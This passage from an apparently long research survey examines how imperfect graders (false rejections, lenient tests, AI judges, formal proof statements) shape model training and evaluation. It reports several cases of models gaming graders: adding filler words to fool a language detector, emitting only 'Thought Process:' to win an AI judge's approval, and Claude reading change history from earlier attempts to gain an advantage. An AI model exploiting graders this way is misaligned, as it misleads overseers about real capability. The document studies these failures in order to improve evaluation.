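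The best model, GPT-5, scored 17.2 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that rewards finding the ideas at every level of novelty without mislabelling others. No model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers considered not novel, and GPT-5 missed all 34 in the most novel group. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.86 for a program that gave every idea a 3. Schopf and Färber describe GPT-5's scores as only slightly different from the reviewers' scores. The models' written explanations were much better than their scores and included most of the reviewers' arguments.

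This benchmark uses reviewers' opinions as the correct answers, so a model would lose marks for recognising a new idea that the reviewers had missed. It also leaves out the papers on which reviewers disagreed, which may include some of the most unusual ones.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a different error. They collected 746 recent computer science papers and used language models to work out the research questions each paper set out to answer. They then gave several AI models the earlier papers each question built on and asked for five research questions. Two AI judges scored the results for novelty. For 50 cases, two human experts compared the paper's own question with GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each judge considered less obvious.

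| Judge | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

Self-preference does not easily explain Gemini's verdicts, because Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's questions in 41 of 50 cases even though it had written out the authors' questions from their papers. The experts said that many of the generated questions imitated the form of a gap in the literature but stayed too close to one earlier paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to score narrowness directly, it also rated the authors' questions as broader, but it had not counted narrowness against the generated questions when judging novelty.

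The comparison gives GPT-5.5 an advantage because its score is the highest of five questions, while the authors have only one, so even a judge that scored at random would usually prefer the model. The two experts agreed with each other on only 60% of cases, and two people are too few to settle what counts as non-obvious. But the first expert and Gemini agreed on only 22% of cases, which is too low to be explained by ordinary disagreement.

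A simple measure of distance from earlier work would not have identified the less obvious questions either. The experts found the authors' questions less obvious than GPT-5.5's, but the authors' questions were slightly more similar to the earlier papers.

### Peer review of novel research

Human experts have more at stake when they judge new ideas, because their scores decide which research gets funded. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment they ran inside a real competition for medical research grants. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. Random assignment matters because reviewers who choose their own proposals might pick the ones they expect to like.

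Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in earlier publications, using the standard keywords that medical databases use to index research. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, so they were not simply favouring what they knew best. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that experts' limited ability to evaluate new ideas fits this pattern better than self-interest does.

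The lower scores could still be correct. New combinations of ideas may fail more often than familiar ones, and nobody carried out all the proposals to see which would have worked. Suppose half of conventional proposals would succeed but only a tenth of unusual ones, and a reviewer likes 90% of the proposals that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. A proposal the reviewer likes then has about an 82% chance of succeeding if it is conventional, but only about 33% if it is unusual.

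| | Conventional | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed, per 100 proposals | 50 | 10 |
| Good impression and would succeed | 45 | 9 |
| Good impression but would fail | 10 | 18 |
| Chance of success after a good impression | 82% | 33% |

A reviewer who supports only proposals that are more likely than not to succeed will reject every unusual one. For every 100 unusual proposals, this reviewer makes 10 errors, all false rejections. Supporting the 27 that made a good impression would result in 19 errors, with 18 failures and one missed success. The reviewer with the fewest errors therefore has a false rejection rate of 100% for unusual work. However, supporting the 27 is the better policy if the benefit of one success is greater than the loss from two failures.

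Evidence from citations suggests that novel research has more failures and more large successes. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017) examined research articles from 2001 across all the sciences. It counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of less closely related journals. About 11% of articles made at least one new combination. Highly novel articles had more variable citation counts than other articles and were more likely to be among the 1% most cited in the long run. However, they were less likely to be top cited in the first few years, and tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected.

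A funder that relied on early citations would therefore undervalue some of this work. But the delay doesn't show that readers thought the articles were wrong. They may not have come across the articles, or may have needed time to learn how to use the results. Citations measure how much other researchers use an article, and a correct article can go uncited for decades.

By contrast, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) found that journals were more likely to accept novel manuscripts. The study used records of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. It measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference list. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novelty even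 among manuscripts with similar reviewer recommendations.

Conventional work had an advantage too. Teplitskiy and colleagues scored each manuscript separately for novelty, based on its most unusual combinations of references, and for conventionality, based on its typical ones. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts were 16.3 points more likely to be accepted than the least conventional fifth. A manuscript could score high on both measures by adding a few unusual combinations to a familiar set of references, so the journals seem to have favoured new work that was well connected to existing research.

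These results may be consistent with the grant experiment. Grant reviewers have to predict whether an idea will work, while manuscript reviewers can examine the results. Authors may also send *Cell* only the novel work that turned out well, which would make such work look better to editors than it is in research as a whole.

All three studies use new combinations of keywords or references as a proxy for new ideas. Schopf and Färber object that such measures can miss that two ideas are the same when they are described differently. The measures would also count a study as conventional if it proposed a radically new explanation but cited the usual journals.

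## What does training on a metric that rejects valid answers do to a system?

Training on such a metric makes a system less likely to produce the valid answers that the grader rejects. In experiments so far, false acceptances have sometimes done far more damage than false rejections, which have mostly slowed learning because the systems could switch to another form of answer that the grader accepted. But most of these experiments used tasks with one right answer that could be written in many ways, and a system that gives up a new method may have nothing equally good to switch to.

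### How one false rejection changes an update

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with other responses to the same task. One round has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of responses to a task.
2. The verifier gives each response *i* a reward *R*ᵢ of 1 or 0.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / SD, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
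4. The program adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Two safeguards limit how much the model changes. Clipping stops rewarding the model once a token's probability has moved too far in one round, and a penalty discourages it from drifting from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and four of them are correct, but the grader rejects one of the four because it uses a new method. Three responses get a reward of 1 and five get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484.

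| Response | Number | Advantage with a perfect grader | Advantage after the false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar method | 3 | +1 | +1.29 |
| Correct, new method | 1 | +1 | −0.77 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.77 |

The update discourages the new method exactly as strongly as it discourages the wrong answers. It also reinforces the familiar method more strongly than it would with a perfect grader.

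Now suppose the problem is so hard that only the response with the new method is correct. A perfect grader would give it an advantage of +2.65. If the grader wrongly rejects it, all eight rewards are 0, so all eight advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from its correct answer.

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by training models on 5,000 difficult mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct response for about 50% of the problems. When AI models regraded the same responses, they found none for 35%. The checker's errors had therefore removed the whole training signal for about 15% of the problems.

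### How much signal is left

Let *r* be the grader's false rejection rate and *a* its false acceptance rate. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − *r*, and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is

*J* = (1 − *r*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *r*,

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. If *J* is negative, training favours wrong answers.

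If a share *p* of the responses are correct, the average reward is *a* + *Jp*. Subtracting this average leaves an expected reward of *J*(1 − *p*) for a correct response and −*Jp* for a wrong one. A perfect grader would give 1 − *p* and −*p*, so the grader's errors multiply the learning signal by *J*.

Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact only if the errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and if the program subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example with four correct responses, *r* is 1/4 and *a* is 0, so *J* is 0.75. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is +0.77 for correct responses and −0.77 for wrong ones, compared with +1 and −1 for a perfect grader. The average signal is therefore 77% of full strength, but the new method gets a negative advantage even though it is correct. *J* doesn't show this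 because it averages over all correct responses.

Published error rates can also give the wrong *J*, which needs the share of correct answers rejected and the share of incorrect answers accepted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and gave errors as shares of all 500 answers. The rule checker had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while the AI verifier had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. Subtracting these from 1 gives 0.896 and 0.502, which are not the verifiers' *J* values.

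The rule checker rejected 52 correct answers. If 300 of the 500 answers were correct, its false rejection rate was 17% and its *J* was 0.83. Its *J* could reach 0.896 only if all 500 were correct. The AI verifier wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168. If *c* answers were correct, its *J* is 1 − 81/*c* − 168/(500 − *c*), which is at most about 0.04. Its verdicts on this set were close to worthless, although a score of 0.502 looks moderately good.

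Cai and colleagues also trained four models with each kind of reward. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Trained with rule checker | Trained with AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

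Every model did better when trained with the rule checker than with the AI judge, despite the checker's false rejections. Three of the models still improved with the AI judge, which would be surprising if *J* had been as low as 0.04 during training. The judge was probably more accurate on the training problems than the AI verifier was on MATH-500.

### Random and systematic errors

A grader's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the task or response, such as its format. A model can learn to avoid or trigger systematic errors, but it can't influence random ones. Rejecting a new method is a systematic error because the grader rejects that method every time.

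Random errors mostly slow learning. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. In tests by Cai and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 31.8% with correct rewards to 27.0% when *J* was 0.85 and 14.5% when it was 0.40. Some of these losses may come from the training set-up, since slower learning lowers the final score if training stops after a fixed number of steps.

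Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic grading errors by deliberately building faulty graders. Their models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, so a program could always check whether an answer was correct. With a perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then trained the models again, introducing one fault at a time into the grader.

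| Fault in the grader | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common way of marking formulas | Rose later, to about the same level |
| Rejects every correct answer written in English | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stopped rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stopped rising too early |
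| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect grader. The effects differed because responses beginning with "Certainly" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly, while responses containing "python" tended to include a program and then an invented result. In the "python" case, training therefore rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers.

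The grader's overall error rate did not predict how much it would harm the models. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But it led to worse final accuracy, probably because training pushed the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

The grader that rejected English is the extreme case of false rejection, because at first it rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. The false rejection rate dropped quickly, although the grader was as faulty as before. An audit done only at the end of training would have found few false rejections, because the models had stopped writing the kind of answer the grader rejected.

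We can infer little about new methods from this recovery. A sum has the same value in Chinese as in English, so the models lost no accuracy by switching. But if a new proof technique is the only way to solve some problems, a model that avoids it will keep failing them. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in a subject, the model cannot learn anything from that subject.

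A model can also lose valid methods even when its grader makes no mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains that if every correct answer earns the same reward, a method with a small early lead appears in more responses, receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still. Training hardly ever reinforces rare methods because so few responses use them. If a model uses a method in one response out of 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will contain it. Correcting the grader once a method is that rare may not bring it back.

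### Repairing false rejections

To test how false rejections affect training, Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 problems on which a rule checker was known to reject correct answers. They trained some models with the rule checker alone. For the others, a small AI model called TinyV reread each answer the checker had rejected and could overturn the verdict.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rule checker only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule checker only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
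|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The clear gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard for rules to check. The other differences are small or inconsistent. The AMC percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, which would make the first model's loss a single question. But the rule checker graded the last three benchmarks, so it may have rejected some correct answers from the models trained with TinyV.

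Leaving out problems with hard-to-check answers did not work better. Models trained on 5,000 other problems with easily checked answers scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, below the models trained with the faulty rule checker. The two problem sets may differ in other ways, but developers who keep only problems a program can grade may lose useful training.

Unlike the models in the arithmetic experiments, these models did not learn to avoid false rejections. The checker wrongly rejected about 20% of responses on average throughout training. One likely reason is that the checker's errors had dozens of causes, so no single change in how the models answered would have avoided them all.

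### Training on lenient tests

Tests that accept wrong programs do not always ruin training either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 short programming tasks, using the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with the larger set of tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of false acceptances did not grow during training, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models already made, without making those mistakes more common.

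Zhang also inspected all 2,821 responses that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others may have failed because of faults in the larger set. Adding tests can therefore replace false acceptances with false rejections.

The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could give a different result. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that did find an exploit. It trained against an AI judge that approved standard opening phrases, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

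### Learning the task or the grader

A system may also learn a grader's unstated requirements. Huang, Bi and colleagues studied this with simulated robots in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026). In one task, the grader requires the robot to press a blue button exactly twice between two groups of presses on a red button. This requirement is not in the robot's instructions, so a robot that follows them can fail.

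One AI model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled the robot, and another, Claude Opus 5.5, improved a library of reusable skills between attempts. Only the library changed, not the weights of either model, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In one version of the experiment, Claude saw only whether each attempt had succeeded, while in the other it could also read the code that defined success. Huang, Bi and colleagues then rewrote the criteria to check only what the instructions asked for, and judged the same test attempts again.

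| Tasks and criteria | Saw only success or failure | Also read the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks whose criteria matched the instructions | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 tasks with mismatched criteria, original criteria | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| The same 16 tasks, rewritten criteria | 47.2% | 45.0% |

Reading the criteria nearly doubled the score on the mismatched tasks, but it gave no advantage under the rewritten criteria or on new tasks.

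The middle column also gives a minimum for the false rejection rate. Of its 320 attempts, 89 passed the original criteria and 151 passed the rewritten ones, so the original criteria must have rejected at least 62 of the 151, or 41%. This assumes that the rewritten criteria are right. The researchers wrote those criteria themselves, but they checked by hand every attempt whose verdict changed.

The model that read the criteria was not necessarily cheating. If the benchmark's designers wanted two blue presses, the model had learned a requirement of the task that the instructions should have included.

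### Rewards that favour typical answers

A grader can also narrow a system's answers without rejecting any of them. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that this happens when people choose between answers to create training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes their idea of typicality bias as annotators' systematic preference for familiar over unusual text.

A small model shows how such a preference could reduce variety. Let π_ref(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* under the reference policy. Suppose the reward is

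*R*(*y*) = *R*_true(*y*) + α log π_ref(*y*),

where *R*_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[*R*(*y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy, and β sets the penalty for moving. Now define *q*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ *q*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is *q* itself. Substituting the reward gives

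π*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*R*_true(*y*)/β).

If α is zero, two equally good answers keep their original proportions. Now suppose α/β is 1 and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Squaring these gives 0.64 and 0.04, so after training the probabilities are about 94% and 6%. The rarer answer would need a true reward higher by α log 4, or about 1.39α, to keep its 20%.

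Rejecting a valid answer outright has a stronger effect. If α is zero but the grader gives the common answer 1 and the rarer one 0, training multiplies the odds in favor of the common answer by exp(1/β). With β at 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become about 88,000 to 1, and the rarer answer practically disappears. These figures describe the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it.

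There is good evidence that later stages of training reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traced the loss to preference training and found that the earlier stage, imitating example answers, preserved variety. After preference training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all had the same meaning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a prompt called for choosing evenly among several options, models picked the same option more than 94% of the time.

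Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for several answers with a probability for each, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The second study's title suggests this could work because a model may still be able to describe a range of answers after training has stopped it from producing the less typical ones one at a time.

This evidence shows the narrowing more clearly than its cause. Typicality bias would reduce variety, but so would an early lead for one method when every correct answer earns the same reward. The bias also differs between graders. The small AI judges that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested hardly favoured predictable stories, so α would be close to zero for them.

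### Why training curves do not reveal the error

Developers usually track average reward during training, which measures only how often the verifier accepts the model's responses. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows from 10% to 50%. The model's true accuracy has fallen from 45% to 40%, even though the rising reward makes training look successful.

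*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a complete training record, including every task, response, verdict and change to the model's parameters, would not expose these accepted errors. Two situations can have the same verifier, starting model and training program, even though every accepted response is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. The verdicts are the same in both, so the updates and later responses have the same probabilities. An alarm that uses only the record will therefore go off equally often in both.

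Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not help identify which ones. Any method of identifying them from the record will, in some possible situation, misjudge a given response at least half the time. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct responses. Doing better requires information from outside the record about which responses are correct.

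Their theorems assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so they cover only wrong responses that it accepts. But the main argument applies equally to false rejections. A rejected response gets a reward of 0 and leaves the same record whether it was wrong or used a valid new method. To tell the difference, someone has to read rejected responses, preferably from early in training, before the model has learned to stop producing them.

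## How can a metric be built to accept valid answers nobody anticipated?

A metric can accept valid answers nobody anticipated if its grader checks what makes an answer correct, such as whether a program works or whether each step of a proof follows. Merely loosening a narrow metric also makes it accept wrong answers. Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers that resemble no reference answer, and 50 of them are valid. A strict grader rejects all 1,000 and so makes 50 mistakes. A looser grader that accepts 90% of the valid answers and 10% of the invalid ones passes 45 valid and 95 invalid answers. Only about a third of the answers it accepts are right, and it makes 100 mistakes.

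In the notation of the first section, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are

*c* / (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*) / *a*.

In the example, 50 answers are valid and 950 are invalid, so the odds that an answer is valid are 1 to 19 before grading. The looser grader accepts 90% of valid answers and 10% of invalid ones, which multiplies those odds by 9. For half of the accepted answers to be right, the multiplier would have to be 19, so a grader that accepts 90% of valid answers could accept only 4.7% of invalid ones. Lowering the threshold raises both percentages, so the grader needs more information about correctness to accept more valid answers without also accepting more invalid ones.

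In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) measured this trade-off with three inexpensive AI judges. The judges graded 1,000 proofs of competition problems, with a reference solution for each. Human experts had passed about 341 of the proofs. The numbers in the table are calculated from Grayzel's percentages.

| Rule for passing a proof | Good proofs rejected | Bad proofs accepted |
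|---|---|---|
| All three judges must pass it | 76 | 45 |
| Two of the three must pass it | 30 | 107 |

The looser rule accepts 46 more good proofs, but also 62 more bad ones. Both rules use the same judges' verdicts, so loosening the rule adds no information about any proof.

### Checking the result instead of the steps

Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced, where possible, rather than the steps it took. Designers often want to check for particular steps in a particular order, but Anthropic found such tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a program can check an online shop's records to confirm that an order exists, whatever route the agent took through the site. OSWorld, which tests agents on a whole desktop computer, uses programs to inspect the files, settings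 and databases an agent leaves behind.

In one of Anthropic's illustrative evaluations, an agent has to repair a login system that lets people in without a password. Two tests check that the repaired system refuses empty passwords, and another check requires the agent to have used certain tools for reading and editing files. An agent that made the same repair by typing a command would pass both tests but fail the tool check. Anthropic included the tool check to show the range of possible graders, and notes that coding evaluations usually rely on tests and a rubric.

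Some steps are part of the success criterion. If an agent has to confirm a customer's identity before paying a refund, skipping the check may leave the same refund in the database, but the company would still consider it a failure. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay on designing tasks for Terminal-Bench, accepts process requirements only as a way to prevent cheating. That seems too strict for the refund case. A designer could instead ask, for each required step, whether the person setting the task would reject a good result obtained without it.

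Checking results requires an environment that the developer can inspect and reset between attempts. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left from earlier attempts. The required result can also be wrong. METR found tasks with instructions to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. A grader may also accept only one of several valid results, as τ²-bench arguably did with the airline ticket.

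### Recognising equivalent answers

For short answers, a grader can compare values instead of characters. It finds the final answer in the response, converts that answer and the reference to a standard form, and tests whether they are equal. On CORE-Bench, the original grader rejected 96.12 because the reference was 96.124991…, an error that allowing for rounding would have prevented.

An AI model can help extract the answer from a response, and a program can then compare it with the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. If a response describes a clock as showing a quarter to four, the model can extract the time as 3:45 for the program to check. The model never sees the reference answer, so it cannot copy it by mistake. Separate programs compare text, formulas, times, lists and positions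 in an image.

More accurate equivalence checks have brought only small gains in training. Gupta and Joshi report that a trained checker called xVerify was far more accurate than a popular rule-based one on fixed sets of answers, but using it to provide rewards improved results by only 0.8 points.

An equivalence check also needs a correct and complete answer key. If a question has two right answers and the key lists only one, the grader will reject the other however it is written. For some tasks, a program can avoid this by testing the answer against the question itself. In the SymPy task described earlier, it could raise a proposed root *x* to the power *n* and compare the remainders, which would accept every root, including the zero that the original function missed. This works only when a program can test the success criterion directly.

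### Tests that any correct program can pass

Bercovich offers a way to tell whether a task description is complete enough to test fairly. If two experts read it and each write a verifier, any solution that passes one should also pass the other. The pyreverse task from SWE-bench Verified would probably fail this condition. An expert who had read only the issue would check the diagrams and have no reason to call a function named `get_annotation`.

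In Bercovich's experience, authors usually write such tests because they build the verifier backwards from their own solution. They should instead write tests from the instructions, and test what a program does on several inputs rather than examine its source code. They should then watch agents attempt the task, because the attempts may reveal valid methods that the verifier has to accept. Bercovich describes this as a process of discovery, so even a careful author should not expect to foresee every method.

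Bercovich also proposes a check for verifiers that accept only one answer. The task author temporarily adds hints to the instructions, including the name of the method, and sees whether an agent can now pass. If the agent still fails, the verifier is suspect. If the agent passes, Bercovich concludes only that the verifier is fair to solutions using that method. A verifier fitted to the task author's own solution could easily pass this check and still reject every other method.

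The two-expert condition has a similar limit. Both experts may know the same standard approach and write verifiers that agree with each other but reject a valid approach neither has seen. Bercovich calls the condition a rough guide. The essay draws on experience with Terminal-Bench and does not measure how well the advice works.

When instructions allow several approaches, an author can widen the verifier or tighten the instructions. Bercovich considers tightening the instructions simpler in most cases. Adding the name `get_annotation` to the pyreverse issue would make the test fair, but only by shrinking the set of valid answers. A benchmark that repairs all its faults this way will have few false rejections but leave little room for new answers.

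Good tests also take a long time to write. Some Terminal-Bench tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours. AI models can write tests faster, but Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests that a model wrote to repair lenient test suites. It found that 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

### A second review for rejected answers

Developers can keep a strict grader and add a second check for the answers it rejects, as Xu and colleagues did with TinyV. Gupta and Joshi report that this check added about 6% to the time for each training step.

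An appeal can do harm if the reviewer is too lenient. Suppose the rule checker never accepts a wrong answer and rejects a share *r* of the correct ones. The reviewer restores a share *s* of those false rejections, but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong answers. The false rejection rate falls to *r*(1 − *s*) and the false acceptance rate rises from 0 to *f*, so the learning signal *J* changes by

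*rs* − *f*.

If *r* is 10% and *s* is 90%, the appeal strengthens the signal only if *f* is below 9%. The fewer correct answers the first checker rejects, the more accurate the reviewer has to be.

Cai and colleagues tested appeals on the four models from their earlier comparison. The table gives average accuracy on the same six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Rule checker only | With appeals | With appeals and a correction |
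|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals alone lowered the average for three of the four models. This could be because the reviewer was lenient, but Cai and colleagues do not establish the cause. Xu and colleagues had better results, but the problems they chose gave the reviewer more false rejections to correct.

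The correction in the last column uses the appeals to estimate *r*. It gives each accepted response a weight of *r* and each rejected one a weight of *r* − 1. Training makes responses with negative weights less likely. If *r* is 0.1, a correct response gets +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, which averages zero. A wrong response that the checker always rejects gets −0.9. Training therefore penalizes wrong answers and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones.

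This average does not protect a new method. If the checker rejects the method every time, the method gets −0.9 every time, just like a wrong answer. The correction uses only the overall rate of false rejections, so it cannot identify which responses were falsely rejected.

Appeals also expose training to the reviewer's weaknesses. The reviewer rechecks every wrong answer that the rule checker rejects, so an answer that exploits a flaw in the reviewer can still earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe AI judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon. A reviewer that compares answers with the reference can accept the same result written in a different form, but it has no basis for accepting a valid answer with a different result.

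### Formal proof

Formal proof checking is the strongest example of a metric that accepts unforeseen answers. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the assumptions and earlier steps. The kernel doesn't compare the proof with a known one, so it accepts any valid proof, including one that uses a new method.

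The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. Somebody has to translate the problem into Lean first, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation expresses what they meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi and two co-authors, 2026) examined how often the translation goes wrong in tests of AI provers, using automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total.

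The checks produced 4,833 findings. A program could certify the fault in 398 of these (the figure in the paper's summary; its detailed results give 399), for example with a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Most of the others are warnings that a statement may be wrong, which a person still has to judge. Several of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of the same benchmark, so one fault can appear more than once. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore caution against reading the counts as error rates.

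Faults in a formal statement can cause either kind of error.

| Fault in the formal statement | What happens |
|---|---|
| The assumptions contradict each other | Any conclusion follows, so a trivial proof passes |
| Part of the problem is missing | A proof of the remaining part passes |
| The statement is false | No proof can pass, including a correct proof of the intended theorem |

Some false statements come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. So the familiar rule (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* fails when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, since the left side equals 3.

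Other problems were already wrong before translation. One problem in a benchmark called ProverBench gives the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* by the formula *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The formula swaps *x* and *u*. The values *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 satisfy the equation and give *u* = 2. The left side of the formula is then about 4.46, but the powers of 2 + √3 are 1, 3.73, 13.93 and so on. Even a perfect prover would score zero on this problem, because the statement it is asked to prove is false.

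The software around the kernel can fail too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the command `apply?` report success without a proof the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this fault in at least three proofs the makers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed.

Provers can help find misstated theorems. The system in *MechGeo* (2026) proved 12 of 14 geometry statements in one benchmark and found counterexamples to the other two, which lacked necessary assumptions. After experts added the missing assumptions, it proved both. Treating the original scores as a measure of ability would have meant counting two statements that were impossible to prove as failures.

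Careful human review does not remove the problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal, which people translated and reviewed by hand. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. In another seven cases, they found mostly trivial assumptions missing from the published papers. The released version corrects these faults. By 2 October 2026, contributors to FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, had made 511 corrections of this kind.

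If a program also does the translation, its mistakes carry over into the grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

Formal proof therefore moves the difficulty from judging the answer to stating the question. This helps in mathematics, because experts can check a statement once and then use it to grade any number of proofs. It helps much less when the new contribution is a useful definition or a good question, since no one could have written a formal statement of it in advance.

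### Scoring with a rubric

Most work has no formal statement, but people can often write a rubric for it. In the method of Yu and colleagues, each criterion has a weight and is either essential or additional. A program scores criteria that it can check exactly, and an AI judge gives the others 0, 0.5 or 1. The total is

score = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ,

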